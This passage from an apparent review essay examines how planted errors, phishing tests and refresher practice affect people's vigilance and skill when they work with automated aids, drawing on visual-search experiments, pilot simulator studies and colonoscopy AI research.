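Becker and colleagues tested planted targets in the laboratory with 102 students, who looked for a letter T among shapes resembling an L. A T appeared in 10% of 250 ordinary trials. In one part of the experiment, the students also had 50 planted trials. After each one, the screen circled any T and told them to look at it. The students found more of the ordinary Ts in this part. It made no difference whether the planted trials came as one block or were scattered among the others.

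A second experiment, with 160 students, had two possible targets, a T and an O. When every planted trial contained the same letter, students became better at finding that letter but no better at finding the other one. A third experiment used eye tracking and found that students looked first at the shapes that resembled the letter they had seen most often in planted trials, which may explain this result. They did not look at more shapes before giving up, so the planted trials had redirected their search without making it more thorough.

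Becker and colleagues think the planted trials probably improved sensitivity, because students found more targets without giving more false alarms. That is hard to establish when false alarms are so rare. In the fourth experiment, planted trials raised the share of targets found from 68.7% to 74.4%. If this gain came only from a looser criterion for reporting a target, a false alarm rate that started at 1% would have risen only to about 1.5%, which an experiment of this size could easily miss. The eye movements are better evidence that something other than the criterion changed.

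The narrow benefit is another reason for an organisation that plants wrong advice to vary the errors. Letters are much simpler than diagnoses, but Becker and colleagues suggest that varied examples from one category, such as weapons, might improve detection of the whole category. An older experiment by Jeremy Wolfe and his colleagues supports this. People who were looking for any tool found a rare tool more often when another tool appeared frequently, but a frequent water bottle did not help them find a rare gun.

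### Bursts of practice with frequent targets

Planting errors throughout normal work interrupts it, so an organisation might prefer short refresher sessions in which errors are common. These sessions will help only if people keep their new criterion for deciding that something is wrong when errors become rare again.

*Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* (Chen and Howe, 2016) describes how Wolfe's group tested this in 2007 with simulated luggage. Participants first had 300 practice trials, in which half of the bags contained a weapon. They then searched 1,000 bags without feedback, and only 2% of these contained a weapon. Ten bursts of 40 extra bags interrupted this search. In the bursts, half of the bags contained a weapon and participants received feedback. Participants did not miss a larger share of weapons in the ordinary bags than in the bursts, so the bursts seem to have removed the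 usual tendency to miss more targets when they are rare. But participants also gave more false alarms, and their ability to tell bags with weapons from bags without them stayed about the same.

The group later tested 125 newly trained airport officers, who searched three sets of bags with few weapons, then a set with many weapons and full feedback, then another set with few. Scientific American's *Baggage Screeners Detect Danger Better with More Danger to Detect* reports that the officers' improvement carried over to the last set. Chen and Howe report that sensitivity also rose, as it did in a similar experiment with specialists who screen for cervical cancer.

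The effect of a burst may not last long. According to Chen and Howe, it wears off over a few dozen trials. In the 2007 experiment, bursts came about once every 100 ordinary bags and increased the number of bags people had to search by 40%. A monthly refresher session would be far too infrequent to maintain a shift in criterion that fades this quickly, although it might still teach operators what particular errors look like.

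Changing the criterion is also a mixed benefit. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications on visual search. When targets were rare, people became much more reluctant to report one, but on average their sensitivity did not change reliably. A burst that reverses this shift would make operators more willing to reject an aid's advice, whether it was right or wrong. As the invented example in the last section showed, this can add as many errors as it prevents.

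Chen and Howe compared planting targets with spending the same effort on a second reader. Their model was the Australian screening programme, in which two radiologists read each mammogram and a third settles any disagreement. In the alternative, one person read each image and spent the time saved on extra images that always contained a target. These planted images made up about 42% of the images that person saw and raised the share containing a target from 4% to 44%. Observers looked for faint letters in one experiment and for blurred discs resembling tumours in another.

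In the first experiment, the analysis gave odds of about nine to one that the planted images increased the share of targets found, and six to one that they increased false alarms. The odds that they improved sensitivity were only about three to one. The second experiment also found no convincing improvement, and Chen and Howe did not recommend a clinical trial. With only seven pairs of initial observers in each experiment, they could not rule out a useful benefit. The comparison was also demanding, since planted targets could have some value without having a clear advantage over a second reader.

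### Simulated phishing

Phishing emails trick people into opening a harmful link or giving away a password. Many employers send their staff harmless imitations and show a short lesson to anyone who falls for one. Trials of this training have been much larger and longer than any on decision aids, and the results are disappointing.

In *Phishing in Organizations* (2022), Lain, Kostiainen and Čapkun followed more than 14,000 employees of a large company for 15 months. Employees who received a lesson after clicking did not become more resistant to phishing, and some results suggested that they became more susceptible. One possible reason is that the lesson reassured them that the company was looking after their security. However, employees' reports of suspicious emails helped the company detect phishing quickly and continued to do so over time.

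In *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (2025), Ho, Mirian and colleagues randomly assigned more than 19,500 employees of University of California San Diego Health to different kinds of training or to none, then sent ten simulated phishing campaigns over eight months. On average, the failure rate of trained employees was less than two percentage points below that of untrained ones. Many people closed the lesson almost immediately. Those who completed an interactive lesson were less likely to fail later, but people who finish a lesson may already be more careful than those who close it.

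The content of the email mattered far more than the training. Fewer than 2% of recipients clicked on a request to update a password, compared with about 31% for a supposed change to the holiday policy. An organisation that sent an easily spotted email in January and a harder one in June could wrongly conclude that its staff had become careless. Trainers who plant errors in automated advice could make the same mistake, so they need to compare operators on errors of similar difficulty.

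A phishing email resembles wrong advice more closely than a projected weapon does, because the harm comes from doing what it asks. But employees don't have to judge each email and record a verdict, whereas an operator has to accept or reject each diagnosis. Also, only people who fail the phishing test get the lesson, and they get it when they want to get on with something else. Ten fake emails in eight months is also very few compared with the one planted trial in six that Becker's students saw. If planted targets work by making targets seem more common, phishing tests may be too rare to have this effect. The trials are therefore good evidence against occasional tests followed by a short lesson, but weaker evidence against frequently planting errors in a task that people are already checking.

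### How often to plant errors, and which ones

None of these studies planted wrong recommendations among the real advice of an AI system that people used at work, so anyone designing such a programme has to rely on inference.

Planting errors makes the aid appear to be wrong more often. Suppose an aid makes ten errors in 1,000 recommendations. To raise the apparent error rate from 1% to 5%, a trainer would have to add about 42 planted errors, more than four for every real one. If each takes five minutes to deal with, together they take three and a half hours. Even then, only about one recommendation in 25 would be planted, a much smaller share than in the laboratory experiments, and we don't know whether that would be enough.

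The extra checking is worthwhile only if operators would otherwise check too little. Planted errors raise the operator's estimate of p (the chance that the advice is wrong, from the earlier calculation) without changing its true value. If the operator was already checking whenever it was worthwhile, planting errors wastes time. It makes more sense where a rare mistake could injure someone and operators have stopped checking because they have never encountered one.

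Organisations may also want to use planted errors to measure performance, but this takes more errors than they may expect. An operator who catches 80% of errors on average would usually catch between 13 and 19 out of 20, a score of 65% to 95%. A manager who sent people for retraining after one score of 65% would sometimes send a good operator who had been unlucky. The measure should also include how often the operator rejects correct advice, as in a trial of the training.

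The aid's own past errors are the obvious source of planted ones because they reflect how the aid actually fails. However, an organisation knows only about the errors that somebody noticed, and the ones nobody noticed may be the ones operators most need to practise catching. Trainers can fill part of this gap by inventing other kinds of errors. They can also hold some kinds back and use them only in occasional tests, to find out whether operators are learning to check the aid's advice or only learning the planted examples.

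### When to reveal them, and how to prevent harm

In Becker and colleagues' fourth experiment, planted trials helped even without feedback, but students who got no feedback improved only on the letter that appeared in most of those trials. Students who got feedback may also have improved slightly on the other letter. Becker and colleagues therefore recommend immediate feedback, particularly after a miss.

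Feedback on every piece of advice could have the opposite effect in everyday work. Caruso and colleagues found that people became even more reluctant to report rare targets in experiments that gave feedback after each trial. Most of that feedback confirmed that they had been right to report nothing, which would have reminded them how rare the targets were. The finding comes from comparing different experiments, and fewer than half of the eligible results had usable data. Still, it suggests that feedback on every case suits a course with many errors better than everyday work, where repeated confirmation that the aid was right may teach operators to stop checking.

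Revealing a planted error quickly is also the main protection against harm. A screener who misses a projected weapon only lets through an ordinary bag, but an operator who accepts a false diagnosis may order the wrong repair, and a doctor may prescribe the wrong drug. The software therefore has to hold the order as soon as the operator confirms it, reveal the error, show the real recommendation and prompt the operator for a new decision. If the software crashes before the operator decides again, the order must stay blocked. Trainers should not plant errors in emergencies, where even a short delay could hurt someone. They also need to keep planted advice out of permanent records and any data that developers use to retrain the aid.

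Even a harmless planted error can distract from a real one. A bag with a projected gun might also contain a real knife, so the screener needs to examine the original image after the system removes the gun. Similarly, an operator who rejects a planted diagnosis still has to diagnose the real fault.

A safer method is to mix closed cases, whose outcomes are known, into the operator's queue. Some TIP systems do this by showing a complete prepared image of a bag with a weapon in it. Riz à Porta and colleagues point out that this works only where screeners cannot see the actual luggage, since they could otherwise notice that it does not match the image. Closed cases would suit a radiologist reading scans from a queue, but not a control-room operator watching a live plant.

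### Can staff recognise planted errors?

Screeners who learn to spot a projection may stop looking for weapons. Riz à Porta and colleagues asked 51 professional screeners to rate 600 TIP images from their own airport. The screeners judged 34% of the images unrealistic, either because the weapon looked wrongly placed or because no terrorist would have hidden it there. One example from earlier interviews was a gun lying on top of a small purse. Screeners judged 65% of images unrealistic when the weapon was projected onto loose items in a tray, compared with only 8% when it was projected into a bag.

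Unrealistic images should be easier to detect, so the 88% score probably overstates how many real weapons these screeners would catch. The score can still help compare them, since screeners who do well on TIP also tend to do well on a separate certification test. The ratings may also leave out some clues, because people can respond to a difference without being able to describe it.

Operators might recognise planted advice by its wording, its timing or an unusual confidence score. A trainer may also write a diagnosis with a cruder mistake than the aid would make. An organisation could check for this by showing experienced operators a mixture of planted and genuine errors and asking them which are which. If they do much better than chance, high scores at work may show only that operators have learned to recognise the signs of a planted error.

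### Deception and trust in management

Planted errors can affect staff even when they know about the programme. Chen and Howe told their observers that they would see many planted targets, and why, because they thought it would be impossible to deceive professional radiologists in a clinic. The observers still became more willing to report a target. They also took an average of 22.8 seconds to decide that an image contained no target, compared with 13.5 seconds without planted targets, so they were probably searching more carefully. An organisation can therefore tell staff that it plants errors and keep secret only which ones they are.

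False feedback is harder to defend. Caruso and colleagues describe an experiment in which telling people that some of their correct answers had been misses made them better at finding rare targets. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* also reports a benefit. But an operator who discovers that a supervisor has invented mistakes has good reason to doubt every later assessment. Caruso and colleagues also cite an experiment in which exaggerated feedback about missed tumours made people too ready to report one.

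The subject of a phishing test can cause resentment even when staff know that tests happen. In December 2020, the internet company GoDaddy sent employees a test that promised a $650 holiday bonus, and it apologised after the Arizona news site The Copper Courier reported the test. The company had made a promise in its own name and then counted the employees who believed it as having failed, though the test may well have been realistic, since criminals do exploit hopes of extra money.

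Planted advice may also make operators lose trust in the aid as well as in management. Bainbridge feared this when she objected to artificially raising a computer's failure rate. If the system clearly labels each planted error when revealing it, operators can at least tell the trainer's errors from the aid's own. They will accept planted errors more easily if missing one leads to an explanation and more practice instead of punishment. Fear of punishment also gives employees a reason to hide their real mistakes, which the organisation needs to hear about to learn where its aid goes wrong.

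## Do people lose skill when automation does the work?

Catching an aid's error is useful only if the operator can then do the work. Many people fear that working with automation erodes this ability. The evidence is hard to interpret, partly because people use the word "deskilling" for four different things.

### Four reasons for doing worse without an aid

Skill decay is one reason operators fail to catch wrong or missing advice. To show that automation causes this decay, researchers would have to test people before they start using an aid and again, without it, months or years later. They would also need a comparison group that kept doing the work by hand, because performance can change for other reasons.

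Beginners who learn with an aid may never acquire the skill. To find out, researchers would have to randomly assign beginners to learn with or without the aid, then test them all without it.

Performance can also dip briefly when a person takes over from automation, even if the skill is intact. Gouraud and colleagues cite laboratory work in which people who had been removed from control of a system reacted slowly and inaccurately. They also review research in which air traffic controllers who were passively monitoring traffic were poor at detecting conflicts between aircraft. Such controllers may still have the skill but lack the picture of the current situation that Bainbridge described. To distinguish this dip from a loss of skill, researchers have to keep measuring performance after the automation is turned off. If people recover within minutes without instruction, they still had the skill.

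Finally, people may put in less effort because help is available. Researchers could test this by tracking where people look, and by comparing the same people when they expect help and when they know none is coming.

Any of the four explanations could account for a single poor result without the aid, but each calls for a different remedy. Practice may restore a decayed skill, while a beginner who never learned the skill needs teaching. A person who has just taken over may only need a few minutes to assess the situation, and someone who has stopped trying needs a reason to make an effort.

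### What fades when people stop practising

Most research on skill decay concerns people who learned something and then stopped doing it. Arthur, Bennett and colleagues (1998), in *Factors That Influence Skill Decay and Retention*, combined 178 results of this kind. They expressed each one as

d = (later score − score after training) / standard deviation

so a value of −1 means that average performance fell by one standard deviation, which is a typical difference between one person and the average. Across all the results, the average was −0.95.

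| Time without practice | Number of results | Average change (d) |
|---|---|---|
| Less than 1 day | 3 | about 0 |
| 1 to 7 days | 89 | −1.01 |
| 8 to 14 days | 13 | −1.52 |
| 15 to 28 days | 19 | −0.93 |
| 29 to 90 days | 33 | −0.65 |
| 91 to 180 days | 7 | −1.39 |
| 181 to 365 days | 11 | −1.03 |
| More than 365 days | 3 | −1.27 |

Arthur and colleagues conclude that longer gaps cause greater losses, but the table shows no smooth decline. People seem to have lost more in the second week than after a year. This is probably because each row combines different studies of different tasks, and some rows contain very few results. The table is good evidence that people lose skill without practice, but an organisation cannot use it to work out how much skill its staff will have lost by a particular month.

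Their summary gives the loss after more than a year as 1.4 standard deviations, slightly more than in the table. It also gives the average person's performance by then as "less than 92%" of their earlier level. The 92% makes more sense as a percentile than as a loss of about 8%. If scores follow a normal curve, a fall of 1.4 standard deviations takes the average person below about 92% of newly trained people, which is a large loss.

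*Procedural skill retention and decay* (2025), a much larger review, gives a clearer estimate of the effect of time. It combined 1,344 results on skills that involve movement, and treated the time without practice as a continuous number of months instead of grouping it into bands. It estimates that people who don't use a skill lose half their gain in accuracy after about six and a half months, and half their gain in speed after about 13 months. These are averages across many tasks, and the review found signs that the rate of loss depends on the type of task and its complexity.

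Arthur and colleagues also found larger average losses in accuracy (−1.00) than in speed (−0.32). An operator may therefore diagnose faults as quickly as ever but get more of them wrong, so a supervisor who only times the work could miss the decline.

Skill also declined more on cognitive tasks, which involve problem-solving and decisions, than on physical tasks, which depend on things like strength and coordination. The average change was −1.15 for cognitive tasks and −0.75 for physical ones. Part of this gap may come from how researchers measured performance. Speed declines less than other measures, and researchers scored it in 28% of the results for physical tasks but only 13% of those for cognitive ones. A rough calculation suggests that this accounts for about a quarter of the gap.

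*Factors Influencing Knowledge and Skill Decay in Organizational Training*, another review, also found that people lose more when a task makes greater mental demands. Arthur and colleagues found that people retained fixed sequences of steps, such as preflight checks, better than continuous tasks, such as tracking a target or solving problems. This second review found the opposite, which is what Arthur and colleagues had expected to find. They suspect they got their result because most of the continuous tasks in their data were cognitive.

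None of this directly measures the effect of automation. An operator with an aid is still working, and may keep some skills by following what the aid does and checking it. How much skill the operator keeps may depend on how actively they follow and check the aid.

### Airline pilots without their automation

Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747-400 simulator for *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*. The pilots averaged almost 18,000 flight hours, with about three-quarters of those hours in aircraft with a flight management computer, which handles much of the navigation. Each pilot flew an arrival, an approach and a missed approach, in which the pilot abandons the landing and climbs away. A second pilot carried out routine requests but offered no advice and pointed out no problems.

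The pilots could still fly by hand, although only two said they at least sometimes practised without either the autopilot or the flight director, which shows the pilot which control movements to make. Flying the arrival without either, the pilots strayed substantially from an assigned course, speed or altitude in 13 of 144 cases, compared with 5 of 144 on autopilot. Casner and colleagues found no statistically significant differences during the arrival.

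Partial automation seems to have caused its own problems. During the missed approach, pilots missed 12 of 32 assigned speeds when they flew by hand with the flight director and automatic throttle on, but only two with both off.

The pilots did much worse when they had to navigate by radio beacons, without the computer. All had learned to do this, but none had kept in practice. Fifteen of the 16 still knew how to tune a beacon and fly to it, but the pilots had more difficulty keeping track of where they were and what to do next. Casner told Inside Science that building and updating a mental picture of the flight is "flat-out intellectual work". Only one pilot completed the flight without a navigation error. Seven misjudged the point at which to abandon the landing, three descended below the permitted minimum altitude, and six flew the wrong heading as they climbed away.

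The experimenters also secretly disabled the system that would have warned the pilots, then made the instruments fail. This resembles a missed alarm, because the pilots had to discover the fault from the instruments.

| | Altimeter lagged | Heading indicator was wrong | All airspeed readings were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Said something was wrong | 16 of 16 | 15 of 16 | 16 of 16 |
| Visibly checked other instruments | 11 of 16 | 10 of 16 | 15 of 16 |
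| Left the assigned altitude or heading, or triggered a stall warning | 12 of 16 | 6 of 16 | 15 of 16 |
| Diagnosed the problem | 13 of 16 | 9 of 16 | 15 of 16 |

Almost all the pilots noticed that something was wrong, but about a third did not visibly check the other, working altimeter or heading indicator. All five who failed to check the other altimeter left their assigned altitude. Checking other instruments was not enough when the airspeed readings failed, because the experimenters had blocked the system that supplied every airspeed indicator, and all of them gave the same wrong reading. Fifteen pilots followed the indicators until the aircraft warned of a stall, and half of the pilots triggered at least four warnings. Spoofed advice can cause the same problem.

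Seven pilots said their airline's regular training at least sometimes covered puzzling instrument readings, but these pilots did no better than the others. Casner and colleagues suggest this training may cover only a few familiar failures.

These results fit the idea that mental skills fade faster than hand control, but they do not prove that automation caused the difference. Casner and colleagues did not test the same pilots earlier in their careers, or compare them with pilots who had used less automation. Some of the pilots may never have been good at diagnosing instrument failures, since three of the 16 did not report much practice at it in their original training. The study also compared different tasks, so navigating by beacon may have been harder than flying by hand.

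Casner and colleagues describe an older experiment in which Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer trained pilots to a good standard, stopped them flying for four months, then tested them again. The pilots had kept most of their ability to scan instruments and handle the controls, but were significantly worse at recalling procedures and keeping track of the flight. They lost these skills because they had stopped flying, not because they had used automation.

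About every two minutes, Casner and colleagues also asked the pilots what they were thinking about. With the navigation computer on, the pilots' thoughts were unrelated to the flight 20% of the time, compared with 5% when they had to navigate without it. Pilots whose minds wandered more also made more navigation errors (a correlation of 0.56, though with only 16 pilots the true value could be anywhere from about 0.1 to 0.8). Casner and colleagues think these pilots may have lost the habit of following the flight when the computer navigates, and so let their skills fade. But the pilots may also have been less attentive on the day of the test, which would have caused errors without any loss of skill.

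### Colonoscopy before and after AI

In colonoscopy, a doctor examines the bowel with a camera, and AI can mark possible polyps on the screen. A standard measure of quality is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous.

In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that began using AI in late 2021. From then on, the date of an examination determined whether the AI was on. The doctors found adenomas in 28.4% of 795 examinations in the three months before AI was introduced, and in 22.4% of the 648 they performed with the AI off in the three months after. The fall of six percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5) is unlikely to be due to chance alone.

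But comparing two periods cannot show that the AI was responsible, because other things changed too. In January 2022, Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme, which freed the centres to examine more patients from their waiting lists. The number of examinations in the study rose from 795 to 1,382. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths* (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, suggested that the doctors may have found fewer adenomas because they were busier or more tired. It is unclear how much busier they were, since some of the extra examinations may have replaced screening work that the study did not count. The patients may also have differed in ways that nobody recorded.

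The later patients were slightly younger, which should lower the detection rate, but included more men, which should raise it. After Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for sex and for whether the patient was at least 60, the odds of finding an adenoma with the AI off were still 31% lower than before. However, splitting patients into two age groups adjusts only crudely for age, and the reason for the examination was unknown for 37% of patients.

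With the AI on, the doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of 734 examinations, more than with it off but fewer than the 28.4% found before the centres had any AI. Budzyń and colleagues cite a combined analysis of 20 randomised trials in which such systems raised the detection rate by an average of about eight percentage points. If the AI had helped this much and nothing else had changed, the rate with it on should have been well above 28.4%. Something may therefore have lowered the rate whether the AI was on or off. Patients or workload could have changed, or doctors could have searched less carefully, which would lower the rate even with the AI on because it can only mark what the camera shows. The difference between 25.3% and 28.4% could also be due to chance.

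Even if the AI did cause the fall, lack of practice is not the most likely reason. The doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies and still regularly worked without the AI. Osmani doubted that they could lose skill so quickly and suggested that they might have changed their habits instead. Budzyń and colleagues similarly suggest that doctors who get used to help may become less motivated and less focused without it. They cite an experiment in which people reading mammograms detected less when they expected computer support. That experiment is direct evidence of the effect of expecting help, but the colonoscopy study did not measure effort or record how long the doctors spent examining the bowel, which might have shown whether they were hurrying.

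In an interview with GI & Hepatology News, Budzyń and Romańczyk said that the fall "points to a genuine change in behavior". They were more cautious a few months later in their reply to letters about the study, where they described their work as hypothesis-generating. In one of those letters, also titled *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) argue that doctors who can rely on AI to spot polyps may reasonably give more attention to other things, such as making sure the camera sees the whole bowel. They call this skill reallocation, and consider it unsafe only if the institution fails to preserve the skills doctors need when the AI is absent or wrong.

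This is plausible, but van de Sande and colleagues go too far when they say that the Polish results show it happening, because the study did not measure how the doctors divided their attention. The doctors found advanced adenomas, the growths of most concern, at about the same rate before and after, roughly six per 100 examinations. That is somewhat reassuring about the harm to patients, but it is not evidence that the doctors had become better at anything else.

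In another letter, Asaf Levartovsky and Uri Kopylov cite an experiment in which doctors' eyes moved less across the screen when they had AI assistance. They infer that doctors may wait for the AI's marks instead of searching systematically. The experiment shows that searching changes while the AI is on, but a further test would be needed to show that the change persists when the AI is off.

In contrast to the Polish study, *Reply to Henry and East* (Okumura and colleagues, 2026) reports that doctors in Japan who used AI for some examinations maintained their performance without it. Those with high detection rates kept their improvement in later examinations without AI, which suggests that they may have learned from it. But this study was also observational. Doctors found invasive cancer in 1.8% of patients examined without AI and 0.7% of those examined with it. Okumura and colleagues attribute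 this mainly to differences between the patients, because the cancers were large and AI is most useful for small growths. Similar hidden differences between patients could also conceal a loss of skill.

A better test would be to introduce AI at randomly chosen centres while others waited, then compare how well doctors in both groups performed without it over the same period. Budzyń and colleagues call for randomised crossover trials, in which the same doctors would work with and without AI in random order. In such a trial, though, any change in habits during the period with AI could carry over into the period without it.

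The same problem could distort trials of the AI. If doctors search less carefully once they are used to AI, a trial that compares their work with and without it will overstate its benefit. In the Polish centres, AI appeared to raise detection from 22.4% to 25.3%, but the doctors had achieved 28.4% before they started using it.

### Learning with an aid

Experienced doctors learned to find polyps before they had AI, but their trainees may have it from the start. Levartovsky and Kopylov worry that trainees who rely on the AI's marks will never develop the search habits of a good endoscopist. But the AI could also teach trainees by repeatedly pointing out polyps they would have overlooked.

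Performance during training does not show how much people have learned. Suppose one group of programming students uses an AI assistant and completes nine of ten exercises, while another group works alone and completes six. If both groups then take a test without the assistant, and the first solves four problems and the second six, the group that did better during the course has learned less. An exam that allowed the assistant would hide this difference. It might still fairly measure how productive the students will be in jobs where they always have the assistant, but not whether they can check its code or work without it.

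Studies of trainee endoscopists illustrate the difference. Budzyń and colleagues cite a randomised trial of how AI affects the number of adenomas trainees find while using it, which tests the aid rather than learning. Okumura and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Orzeszko and others, who report that trainees did better in later colonoscopies if their initial training included AI. This is closer to a test of learning, and the result is encouraging. But the study was retrospective, so the trainees who had AI may have differed from the others in ways that also affected their later work. Improvement in later colonoscopies is evidence of independent skill only if the trainees performed them without AI.

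How people use an assistant probably also affects how much skill they keep. A student who tries a problem first and then compares answers still practises solving it, while one who copies the answer practises very little. An experiment that only compares having an assistant with not having one may average the effects of these two habits.

### Which skills are most at risk?

Manual control skills seem to last longest, at least in people who once learned them well. Arthur and colleagues found smaller losses on physical tasks. The pilots could still fly by hand although they rarely practised without the flight director, but they had more trouble working out where they were and what their instruments meant.

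Diagnosis doesn't always fade first. In the cabin experiment described earlier, students who had spent two hours with the full aid became slightly worse at controlling the oxygen by hand, but not at diagnosing faults. The aid had done all the controlling, but the students had checked its diagnoses throughout. People may be most likely to lose the skills they stop using. A decision aid takes over diagnosis, so users who also stop checking its advice no longer practice a kind of skill that already fades relatively quickly.

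The judgement needed to check an aid, such as knowing which readings could prove it wrong, is therefore probably most at risk, although no experiment here has measured its decline over years of using an aid. Many of the pilots had trouble with this judgement. They noticed that something was wrong but did not always look at the instrument that could have shown them what it was.

As operators lose this judgement, their checks find fewer errors and become less worthwhile, as they did for the inattentive operator in the earlier calculation. Operators who stop checking for this reason get even less practice and become even worse at checking.

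Losing this judgement also makes it harder to take over from the automation, because operators need it to decide when to step in and then to find the fault without the aid's diagnosis. Good manual control is little help if they are adjusting the wrong valve.

The decline can also go unnoticed for a long time, because as long as the aid is right, an operator who accepts all its advice gets the same results as one who could have done the work alone.

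## Does regular practice without automation keep the skill alive?

If an organisation switches an aid off for a planned period, it can find out who can still do the work without it. The people who take over also practise the skill, and they may watch the automation more closely when it comes back on.

### Ten minutes at the gauges

The evidence that practice without automation makes people watch it more closely comes mostly from one experiment. In *Effects of adaptive task allocation on monitoring of automated systems* (Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy, 1996), people steered and managed fuel in a flight simulation for three 30-minute sessions while an automated system monitored the engine gauges. One group took over the gauges for ten minutes in the middle of the second session, then handed them back. In another group, only people who had been missing too many of the automation's failures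 took over. The control groups' gauges stayed automated throughout.

All the groups detected few failures in the first 40 minutes. The two groups that then did ten minutes of manual work detected significantly more afterwards. According to a review for the US nuclear regulator, the NRC, the improvement was about 66%. If this is a relative improvement, someone who had been catching 30% of failures would now catch about 50%. The experiment ended 40 minutes after the manual period, so nobody knows whether the benefit would have lasted a whole shift.

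*Triggering adaptive automation in naval command and control* points out that attention slips when people have too little to do, which is a reason to give them work back in quiet periods. But that doesn't seem to explain why doing a task for ten minutes would make people better at watching it in this experiment, because they were steering and managing fuel the whole time.

The manual period may instead have changed where people looked. While the automation handled the gauges, a glance at them seldom revealed anything that needed action. During the manual period, people had to deal with every malfunction themselves. If malfunctions were as frequent as in the 1992 experiment, they would have had 16 to deal with in ten minutes, compared with two to seven when the automation was on. The manual period would then have worked much like the bursts of frequent targets in baggage screening, whose effect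 wears off quickly. It may also have reminded people that the gauges were still their responsibility. An experiment could distinguish these explanations by giving other groups a ten-minute break or a spoken reminder instead of the manual period.

Returning the gauges only to people who were missing failures spared everyone else the interruption. This would be hard to copy at work, because a reliable aid fails too rarely for a supervisor to judge how well anyone detects failures. The organisation would have to plant errors or directly measure whether people are checking.

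In this experiment, the automation failed by not responding to malfunctions, so the result may not extend to wrong advice. Adaptive automation changes how much it does according to the person's state or performance, and the NRC's review found no other experiment on whether it helps people deal with its failures. In *Dynamic decision aiding*, Hilburn likewise calls the evidence for better monitoring and skill retention preliminary, and notes that most of it comes from control and monitoring tasks.

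### Refreshers in a simulated plant

In *Counteracting skill decay* (2014), Kluge and Frank tested more directly whether practice preserves a skill. They ran two experiments, each with 68 people who learned to start up a simulated process plant. People who later practised the start-up or demonstrated it kept the skill, although demonstrating it took more mental effort. Those who rehearsed the steps without operating the plant, or took a knowledge test, remembered the procedure but became moderately worse at carrying it out. Operators could therefore pass a written exam and still struggle at the controls.

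*Is there one best way to support skill retention?* (Frank and Kluge, 2018) compared refreshers in three further experiments, each with 80 engineering students. The students spent two hours learning to start up a plant that separates waste water into purified water and gas. The procedure had 13 steps, such as opening a valve to a set flow rate once a tank had reached a certain level. The sequence was fixed in one experiment and branched at the end, depending on a temperature, in another. In the third, the students had to run a second, shorter sequence at the same time.

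A week later, some students practised the start-up four times with the manual beside them. Others tried it once from memory, after reading that a small town's water supply depended on them. A third group did written exercises, such as putting the steps in order and finding errors in a faulty sequence. Each refresher took about half an hour, and the remaining students had none. In the third week, everyone started up the plant without help. The table shows the average share of possible mistakes that students made on their first attempt.

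| Refresher | Fixed sequence | Branching sequence | Two sequences at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practice with the manual | 26% | 35% | 35% |
| One attempt from memory | 39% | 60% | 48% |
| Written exercises | 42% | 60% | 43% |
| None | 53% | 67% | 64% |

Taken together, the refreshers clearly reduced mistakes in the fixed and parallel tasks. In the branching task, only practice seems to have helped much, and the overall difference could be due to chance.

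Practice had the best results in every column, but the comparison with testing was uneven because students who practised started the plant four times and tested students started it only once. Testing might have done as well with the same number of start-ups. In the branching task, tested students produced more purified gas on average than those who had practised (160 litres compared with 106), though this difference could also be due to chance.

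Students who practised still lost some of their skill. In the parallel task, their average output fell from 435 litres at the end of training to 294, while the average for students with no refresher fell from 490 litres to 44. These figures exaggerate the loss because they compare each student's best attempt after training with the first attempt two weeks later, although an operator may get only one attempt when automation fails.

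The students also had to check the level of one tank every 50 seconds. In the fixed task, those who had practised made 1.2 of the three checks on average, and those without a refresher made 0.3. Practice may also help people notice faults by making the skill easier, which leaves more attention for monitoring. In the parallel task, however, refreshers as a whole made no clear difference to these checks.

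### Planning flights by hand and by tablet

The students in the simulated plant stopped doing the task between sessions, whereas Volz (2018) studied people who kept doing a task, but with an aid. She taught 59 students to calculate headings, speeds, distances, times and fuel with an E6-B, a circular slide rule that pilots use to plan flights. Once they could complete a practice test without errors, they returned every two weeks for five sessions, and 46 finished.

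Everyone used the slide rule in the first session. After that, one group continued with it, another alternated between the slide rule and a tablet version that did the calculations, and a third used only the tablet. In the last session, everyone used the slide rule again.

The share of correct answers fell by 40 percentage points among students who had relied on the tablet and by 20 points among those who had worked by hand throughout, a difference that was barely statistically significant. The final scores were 37% for the tablet group, 47% for the alternating group and 50% for the manual group, but these differences could be due to chance. The tablet group found the last session much harder, rating its workload at 5.7 on a 20-point scale, compared with 2.6 for the manual group.

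The tablet may not have harmed the students' skill. By the last session, the tablet group had not used the slide rule for eight weeks, and the experiment had no comparison group that used neither tool during that time. Using the tablet might therefore have slowed the loss of skill, sped it up or made no difference. The result does suggest that working with an aid is a poor substitute for practice.

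Practising by hand did not maintain the original standard either. The manual group's score fell from 73% to 53% in the first two weeks, then stayed at about that level. The experimenters deliberately gave no feedback, so students who had misremembered a step could repeat the mistake in every session. An organisation that switches off an aid for practice should therefore tell people afterwards what they got wrong.

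Volz also interviewed six pilots, who thought calculation and estimation were the planning skills most likely to fade. They preferred to let a computer do the exact calculation and check it against their own rough estimate. For example, an aircraft that burns 7.5 gallons an hour uses 25 gallons in three hours and 20 minutes. A pilot who expects "three and a bit hours at seven or eight gallons" will notice if the tablet shows 52, though probably not if it shows 27. Estimating the answer before looking at the screen takes seconds and exercises some of the judgement needed to catch wrong advice. Nobody in the experiment tried this as a refresher, so its effect on skill is unknown.

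### What counts as manual flying?

Practice can only preserve the skills it exercises. In 2017, the FAA, the US aviation regulator, defined manual flight operations as managing the flight path by manually controlling one or more of pitch, bank, yaw and thrust. The definition, which Friedrich (2021) quotes, includes flying with a flight director. It also says manual flight requires basic knowledge as well as proficiency.

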